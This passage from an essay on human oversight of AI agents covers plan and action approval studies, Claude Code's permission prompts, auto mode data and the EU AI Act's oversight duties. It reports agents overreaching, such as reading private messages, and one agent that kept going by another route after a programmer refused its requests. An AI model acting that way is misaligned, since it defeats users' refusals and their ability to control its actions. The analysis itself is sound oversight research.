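| One hotel costs 18,000 yen a night | Can catch it only if the payment request lists each night | The same |
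| The booking site adds unwanted insurance | Can catch it only if the payment request lists each item | The same |
| The agent makes a non-refundable booking that it doesn't classify as consequential | Gets no request | Gets no request |

The consultant has an advantage with the first two errors, but not with the others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command. For example, the plan "book hotels within budget" is correct, and the mistake appears only when the agent fills in the price.

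A payment request that shows only the total could hide an expensive hotel. Five nights at 8,000 yen and one at 18,000 come to 58,000 yen, less than the 60,000 the user was prepared to spend on six nights. To check the request without relying on memory, the user needs to see a list of the nights alongside the original limit.

Unwanted insurance is a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into a choice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for such designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to split their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and some became less aware of what was on the page. They were also reluctant to let the agent handle payments.

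*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever approves it. A nonrefundable payment stays nonrefundable even if the user approved it, so an agent could reserve refundable rooms first and leave the final payment until the user has checked the whole trip. Users seem to care whether an action can be undone. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 students try a general-purpose agent on five tasks. Their desire to approve the agent's actions was by far the strongest for the email task, in which the agent took an irreversible action without asking.

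### An experiment with six everyday tasks

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, used almost the same trip in an experiment with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Participants worked on six tasks, in random order, in one of four groups of 60 to 64 people:

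- One group could change neither the plan nor the actions.
- One group could check each action and then accept it, comment on it or replace it.
- One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps.
- One group could do both.

Experts rated the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole task with every necessary detail. The last four columns show the percentage of runs with a correct result.

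| Task | Plan as written | Plan after editing | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarm setting | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
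| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Participants in a pilot study had rated the first three tasks as riskier than the others. These were also the three with flawed plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality.

Editing helped most clearly with the currency exchange. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it always left out the second transaction. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, which a tutorial had taught them to do, but only 10% to 13% of the runs with an editable plan succeeded.

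In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8 p.m. The original plan was correct, but editing made the results worse, and success fell to 75% among participants who could edit only the plan. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details the agent needed.

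The plan for the trip was correct and told the agent to ask the user to choose a route, but the agent usually selected the wrong one itself. People who checked each action could correct this, which raised their success rate significantly, but only to 22% or 23%. Even with a top-rated plan, the agent got the wrong result in about a third of runs across the experiment. Nearly half of those failures came from a wrong value, such as the route number, and nearly all the rest came from the agent failing to produce a valid action.

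Overall, the four groups did not differ significantly in success. The group involved in both stages had the highest average, but it was only two percentage points above that of the group involved in neither.

### Trust that did not follow the plan

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a lower-rated one. Trust was calibrated in 50% or 51% of cases in every group, so editing the plan did not help people judge it. Trust in the finished result was calibrated in 64% to 66% of cases, again with no significant difference between groups.

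Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan saw the same three flawed plans and the same three sound ones. On average, they distrusted the flawed plans 13% of the time, and the sound plans just as often. If they had rejected every plan they distrusted, they would have caught 13% of the flawed ones, no better than if they had rejected the same number of plans at random.

This comparison is a little harsh. The credit card plan counted as flawed because it lacked a step, but it worked in 78% of the runs with no user involvement, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The currency plan, however, never worked in these two groups, and only 11% of one and 20% of the other distrusted it before seeing the result. Afterwards, 48% and 44% did, but the agent had already exchanged the money.

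He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they were clear and logical and covered most of the task. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". Participants with more experience of automatic assistants tended to be slightly worse at judging the results.

The results were poor even though most people took an active part. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could check actions intervened in at least one task. Anyone reading a log of these interventions would have seen what looked like active supervision. Involvement also made the work more demanding and reduced people's confidence.

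The experiment has limits. Participants weren't spending their own money, and they earned only £0.05 extra for each good plan or correct result. Current agents would also make far fewer of these mistakes, which would improve the average outcome but wouldn't show that users have become better at finding the mistakes that remain.

Recent studies suggest that people still struggle to oversee agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a record of an agent's steps. A display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. *Waypoint*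 (2026) tested a tool for reviewing a coding agent's plan section by section. Participants felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone, but did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan. A better planning screen may therefore make people more willing to approve a plan without helping them understand it.

The evidence for checking individual steps is more encouraging. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that people could inspect, question and redirect as it worked. It reports that people verified the work better, and that those who checked more carefully trusted the output more. He and colleagues likewise found that involving people in the actions brought more consistent benefits than involving them in the plan.

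### Judging before seeing the recommendation

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for approval in software security. An approval would count only if the person had seen the evidence and the machine's uncertainty, and had formed a judgement before seeing its recommendation. For the trip, the user might write down the date for Nara and the price limit for each night before seeing the itinerary, just as a surgeon could mark the stitches before seeing a robot's plan.

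This would take too long for every action, so Ghanem reserves it for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, provided there is time for a proper review. The machine could perform reversible actions by itself within limits that a responsible person set, and people would check a sample afterwards.

In seeded-error tests, the planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own. Ghanem also proposes a measure that could correct for this. It divides the share of the agent's own errors that a user misses by the share of independently planted errors the user misses. If a user misses 60% of the agent's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a test that used only planted errors would make the user look much too reliable. A ratio of 1 means the user misses both kinds equally often.

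Earlier experiments found that people rely less blindly on a machine if they have to decide before seeing its answer, which gives the proposal some indirect support. But Ghanem reports no new experiment, so the effect of the order on approval is still a hypothesis. So is the claim that checking a sample catches more errors than approving every action when there are very many actions.

### Promotion skill by skill

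*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. The agent would start by observing, then produce drafts for a person to review, then prepare work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally work alone under monitoring. An agent might search for flights alone but still need approval to pay for them.

Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person has to correct. This rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If a validated quality score is available, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must also authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far or the agent faces work too unlike what it has seen before.

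The correction rate has the same flaw as an approval rate. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong and the limit for promotion is 3%. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the errors corrects 9% of the outputs, so the agent isn't promoted. If the reviewer gets tired and catches only 20%, the correction rate falls to 2%. The agent now meets both conditions on corrections, because its rate is falling and below the limit, but it hasn't improved. An agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted, because its rate could not fall.

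Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend regularly testing the reviewer with planted errors. These tests would need to be a condition of promotion to prevent the mistake in the example. They would also be useful after promotion, when the person reviews fewer outputs and so corrects fewer, making the demotion rule less likely to take effect.

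Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. A second AI model scored the agent's outputs, and the average rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the agent received structured material on an expert's methods. The pilot tested the quality of the outputs, not the rules for promotion and demotion. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which software can demote a skill after a severe failure but only a person can promote it. Sensitive actions, such as large refunds, always need approval. The scheme does not specify how ordinary results should change a skill's level.

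### Stepping in without shutting down

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, examines what happens after a person notices a problem. If the only control is an emergency stop, people may let a doubtful process run because restarting it is costly. They may also switch off a safeguard and forget to turn it back on, as some lorry drivers do with automatic braking. Herrmann wants systems to offer temporary interventions that end automatically or are easy to end, with the machine ready to resume.

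He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. The simplest is to pause a process or reject a decision. At higher levels, the user takes over or changes the current decision; alters the rules for one case; experiments with those rules; adjusts them for future cases; or manages effects across several processes. In the trip example, the user could reject one hotel, replace it, or lower the price limit for that night, while the agent kept the rest of the booking.

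This would make it much easier to refuse the plan than to cancel the trip later, but the user still has to notice that the hotel is too expensive. Herrmann doesn't expect people to watch every process in detail, so the system has to make the relevant information easy to find. Employers also have to support staff who intervene, because many employees otherwise won't dare to reject a machine's decision.

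Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, without running an experiment. Individual controls of this kind already exist, such as a heating system's party mode, but he knows of no complete interface that combines them. Testing one would be hard because interventions are meant for rare problems that researchers can't easily predict or reproduce in a laboratory.

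## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Programmers who use a coding agent approve both its plans and its individual actions, and a mistake can damage their own files. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Some commands only list the contents of a folder, while others can erase a disk. Anthropic has published figures on how often users approve plans and commands, and has tested the command prompts with deliberately planted errors.

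### How Claude Code asks

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user reads the request and allows or refuses it, which is action approval. Manual mode was the default when the company released an automatic alternative in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes that default as deliberately conservative.

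In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a plan, normally without editing the source code. The user can change the plan in a text editor and then has three choices:

- Approve it and continue in auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges dangerous.
- Approve it and review each edit.
- Keep planning and tell Claude Code what to change.

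Approving a plan therefore also determines how closely the user will supervise the rest of the work. If a sound step such as "move the customer records to the new table" led to a command that deleted the old table too early, a user who chose auto mode would depend on the automatic check to stop it. A user can also approve a plan by accident, because the key combination that normally switches modes approves the plan if pressed while a plan is awaiting approval.

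Users can avoid prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that allows certain commands, or starting Claude Code in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks.

### What users approve and what they switch off

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Many users had also stopped seeing some or all of the prompts.

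| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The 97% covers only the prompts people still saw, so it overstates how much of the agent's work a person looked at.

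Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. About three quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. If they do this consistently, they could have a high approval rate and still pay close attention to the few requests that matter.

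The difference between plans and commands probably comes largely from how much information they give the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw command on one line, gives very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had let actions through automatically and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file, so a programmer who reads only the command can't tell whether it is safe.

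A plan in ordinary language gives the programmer more to disagree with, but a programmer can reject a plan without having noticed a danger in it. Users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning, and they might do so to request another library or an extra test, so some of the 39% must reflect taste. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people distrusted sound plans as often as flawed ones. Anthropic would have to plant harmful steps in plans to find out how many its users catch.

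### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran such a test for command prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

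The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's check blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' detection rate was well below the rates of 25% and 79% in the two space-capsule studies of wrong diagnoses.

The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could come from differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But the decline also fits what Salerno and colleagues heard in interviews. One programmer stopped caring after a run of similar requests, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

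Real users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than a harmless one, and their approval was little more than a formality.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, the check and the people both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

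| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

### Putting a person behind the check

Having a person review everything the automatic check allowed would have added little protection in this study. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused 6 of those, or about 5%. Human review would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the person would also have had to review all the harmless commands. Adding the check after human review would help far more, because it blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that people approved.

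If people's mistakes were unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). They caught 6, and a result that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people too, so a human reviewer adds less protection than the two detection rates suggest.

The 5% estimate is rough: with only 116 cases, the true figure could be from about 2% to 11%. The testers also worked without a check. Having one might have made them more complacent if they knew about it, or kept them fresher if it cut the number of prompts. But even if they had caught 17% of these commands, their rate early in a session, they would have stopped only about 20 of the 116.

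The person could instead review only the actions that the check flags as suspicious. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this kind of arrangement with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

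One group decided whether to approve each action and blocked about 60% of the overreach. For another group, an automatic check allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 54% of the overreach, which was no better than the group that judged every action.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many would welcome. But 43% of the group with the check also let it read private messages. Even a check that finds every questionable action protects users only if they refuse the bad ones.

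Yan had a third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act, and they blocked less overreach than either other group.

When the check blocks an action, Claude Code normally looks for another way to do the task or asks the user directly, without showing a permission prompt for the blocked action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual prompts. These prompts deserve more attention than usual because the check has repeatedly blocked actions by then, but Yan's results give little reason to expect users to refuse the dangerous ones.

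### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer, so it has a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison still accepted the main conclusion and called confirmation fatigue real, but he pointed out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks.

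The testers worked in a test environment. A programmer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read a command, so 13.6% may be too low for real projects. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than ambiguous ones. These effects bias the figure in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is larger.

Anthropic also gives no false-rejection rate for the testers. This is a more basic gap, because we can't judge from the 13.6% alone how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. Two other experiments measured false rejections. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. With a conventional prompt, they let 55% of unsafe requests through and refused about 8% of harmless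 ones.

| Test | Bad actions among those shown | Bad actions stopped | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompts | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, person judges every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

People in both of the other experiments clearly distinguished bad requests from good ones. They also saw bad requests far more often than Anthropic's testers, who saw only one per session, and this frequency probably kept people in the other experiments alert. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary use in this respect, so its low detection rate is plausible even though the testers had nothing to lose.

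The automatic check's published false-rejection rate comes from an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The miss rate in the later study was lower, at 11%, perhaps because a planted command is more obvious than real overreach. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions at the prompt, so attentive people do sometimes stop a real mistake.

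Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, manual sessions would contain more harm even if both safeguards worked equally well. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

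This is good evidence that an automatic check catches more obviously dangerous commands than a person who clicks through dozens of prompts, but weaker evidence that it catches more than a person who carefully reviews a few. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

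A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it run and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. A turn here is the work Claude Code does from when it starts until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
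| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that experienced users supervise differently, and perhaps better. Someone who approves every action can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong, and experience may help them judge when that is. On this view, a person must be able to intervene when it matters but doesn't have to approve everything. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this some support, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary.

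The same figures can also mean less supervision. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder concluded that they give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The interruption rate appears to exclude refusals at permission prompts, so a user who switches from approving actions to interrupting could seem more active while objecting less often overall. In the survey, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee described this approach as crossing fingers and hoping.

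Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to give Claude Code missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if their reasons are distributed the same way, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action.

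The comparison also does not show that experience caused the change. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default at the time pushed new users towards manual approval. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

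The higher interruption rate makes it unlikely that experienced users have stopped watching altogether. But the August study tested people only at prompts, so it can't show whether they would interrupt a harmful action partway through a turn.

### Reviewing the changes that matter most

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, it announced that the automatic check would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. The August results come only from Claude Code, and a check that detects destructive commands may not be as good at detecting harmful emails or purchases.

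Users now have fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. According to its documentation, auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Users can keep auto mode's check for routine work and add rules that require a prompt for chosen commands, such as those that publish code.

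That arrangement fits the evidence better than requiring approval for everything, because the person sees few prompts and knows why each one matters. But a fresh tester still caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so the reviewer also needs better information. Hossain and colleagues tested this by showing people the exact action, the original instructions and how earlier steps led to the request. In one of their examples, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent's request to send a file looked harmless until the reviewer learned that the agent had built the file from the raw invoices.

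With the fullest display, people approved 24% of unsafe requests instead of 55%. They also refused 14% of harmless ones instead of 8%, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, fifty decisions would take nearly half an hour. Few programmers would accept that for routine commands, but 33 seconds is reasonable for one change to a live database.

A refusal also has to cover what the user objects to. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits. Someone who refuses a command to delete a table may object only to that command or to any deletion. If they object to any deletion, they also have to forbid deletion itself.

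## Laws that require a human overseer

Programmers who use Claude Code can largely choose how closely to supervise it. Makers and users of riskier systems will have less choice in the European Union, because its AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. That class includes many surgical robots that contain AI. A hospital might still comply with the Act even if its surgeons only nominally approve what the robot does.

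### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
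4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

The maker can build the necessary measures into the machine, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

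In an official FAQ, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) distinguishes the deployer from the "user" in medical device law, meaning anyone who uses the device. With a surgical robot, the hospital would normally be the deployer and the surgeon the user.

For surgical systems, Article 14 only requires the maker to make oversight possible. The maker could comply even if surgeons approved every plan unread, provided the screen gave them everything they needed. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement.

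### How a surgical robot comes under the Act

Whether the Act applies to a robot depends on whether it uses AI, not on how autonomous it is. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot that learned from demonstrations, clearly meets this definition. A milling robot that only follows a programmed path may not, even though it removes bone by itself. Article 14 could therefore cover a level 1 robot that has learned where to draw a forbidden region, but not a more autonomous robot without AI.

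A robot's AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an independent body must assess the device before sale. According to MDCG, the second condition covers all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, the higher risk classes in EU device law. It doesn't cover devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption. A lawyer quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, gave AI that controls a surgical robot as an example of a safety component.

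The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a component qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that outlines a prostate for a waterjet would therefore qualify if a wrong outline could send the jet into the sphincter, even if its maker sold it only as a way to save time. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on the classification, so the maker couldn't avoid the high-risk class by having a surgeon approve every outline.

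None of these duties applies to surgical robots yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including most medical devices with AI, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

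The rules for medical devices could change again before then. In December 2025, as part of a wider revision of device law, the Commission proposed taking these devices out of most of the Act. The Council and the Parliament decided against this in the amending law, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But Taylor Wessing, another law firm, expected the wider revision to become the main forum for deciding how the Act and device law fit together.

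### The duties and the five conditions for control

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave to the maker or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The overseer can learn the system's limits and interpret its output | Whether the screen would reveal a particular error |
| Competence | The hospital assigns competent, trained people | How much training is enough |
| Time | Nothing explicit | How long the surgeon has, and with how many other tasks |
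| Power to refuse | An override, a way to stop, and the authority to use them | What a refusal costs the patient |
| Own judgement | The overseer can remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes the decision |

The clearest gap is the lack of any reference to time. STAR's needle passes through the bowel in half a second, and a court might decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in that time. But the maker and the hospital have to work out for themselves how much time is enough.

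The rules on the power to refuse are the most detailed, but even these are hard to apply to surgery. A milling robot can stop its cutter at once and leave the patient's knee half cut. An ordinary stop button is enough if "safe state" refers only to the machine, but if it includes the patient, the maker would also have to show that a surgeon can safely finish by hand.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on makers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and they examine how hard the duty would be to enforce. A maker could put a warning in the manual and claim to have made surgeons aware. But in the laboratory, people who had seen an aid fail relied on it less blindly than people who had only been told it could.

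Neither article requires anyone to measure a detection rate, and the logs alone aren't enough to calculate one. Heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reported that in May 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements. Those guidelines could include such a measurement, but a maker could also introduce one without waiting for them. Article 14 lets the maker specify oversight measures for the hospital, and Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions included regular simulator tests with flawed plans, the hospital would probably have to run them.

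### Official guidance that asks for measurements

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists common assumptions about human oversight and gives cases in which they proved false. In Poland, for example, staff at job centres were allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories. In practice they had little power to do so, because they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

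The EDPS also describes a study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals by the Commission's research centre. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Giving them better information or an easier way to stop the system would not correct this behaviour.

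The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the analysis into things an institution can check, and several of them fill gaps in the Act:

- **Time:** Overseers have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while they review.
- **Power to refuse:** They can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.
- **Own judgement:** The institution periodically tests how they decide without the machine.
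- **Measurement:** The institution tracks the error detection rate, regularly plants anomalies, and records how accurately and quickly people respond.

The last item is a seeded-error test. X-ray security screening already uses such tests routinely. Software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where they don't harm anyone or impair the operators' performance, which suggests testing surgical robots' operators on simulators and cadavers.

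The checklist is voluntary, and the EDPS wrote it for EU institutions rather than hospitals. According to the checklist, a system isn't ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. By that standard, STAR was far from ready when its operator had to correct a third of its stitches in live pigs, even though those corrections were some of the best evidence of active supervision.

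### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, objects to the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some emphasise that an official has the final say, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful. He argues as follows:

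1. The policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and override its mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The algorithm's flaws therefore still harm the public.
4. Meanwhile, the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so agencies adopt it. When it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

The fourth step adds that a weak safeguard can lead a regulator to approve a machine it would otherwise reject. Suppose a regulator would accept one harmful cut in 200 operations, and a robot makes one in 50. The regulator could approve the robot on the assumption that surgeons will stop at least three quarters of these cuts. If they actually stop a quarter, patients will suffer three harmful cuts in 200 operations instead of one. The regulator would have rejected the robot without the promise of supervision. In cases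 where it would have approved the robot anyway, even a poor supervisor prevents some harm.

The second step is too strong as a general claim. Detection rates in the experiments ranged from 13.6% for dangerous commands to 79% for wrong diagnoses, and people stopped more unsafe requests when they had better information. Government officials also differ from surgeons, who may have 20 minutes to study a plan for a patient they know. But because the rates vary so much, an agency has no basis for assuming that its own overseers will do well.

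Because of that uncertainty, Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. Second, the public reviews these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only with approval. The policies he surveyed are instead based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

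For a surgical robot, a regulator could take the public's place in the second stage, and the maker would submit results from tests in which surgeons were given flawed plans. These tests would be expensive, and a small one could make surgeons look more reliable than they are in routine work. But a safety case that assumes good supervision without testing it deserves even less trust.

### Blame without control

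In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the shift of blame that worries Green. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors had iced up and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they barely understood. They made serious mistakes, but airlines and manufacturers had shaped how well prepared they were. The Tempe crash is a less clear case, because the operator was watching a television show and could have seen the pedestrian in time. Elish's argument requires only that the blame be out of proportion to the operator's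 control, so it can hold even when the operator is partly at fault.

A surgeon could end up in the same position. If a registration error tilts the cut while everything on the screen looks right, the surgeon has the formal power to stop the robot but no good reason to use it. Under the FDA's view that surgeons directly control every robot it clears, the surgeon would still be responsible. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats and recommends investigating the causes of a failure, including alarms, procedures and training.

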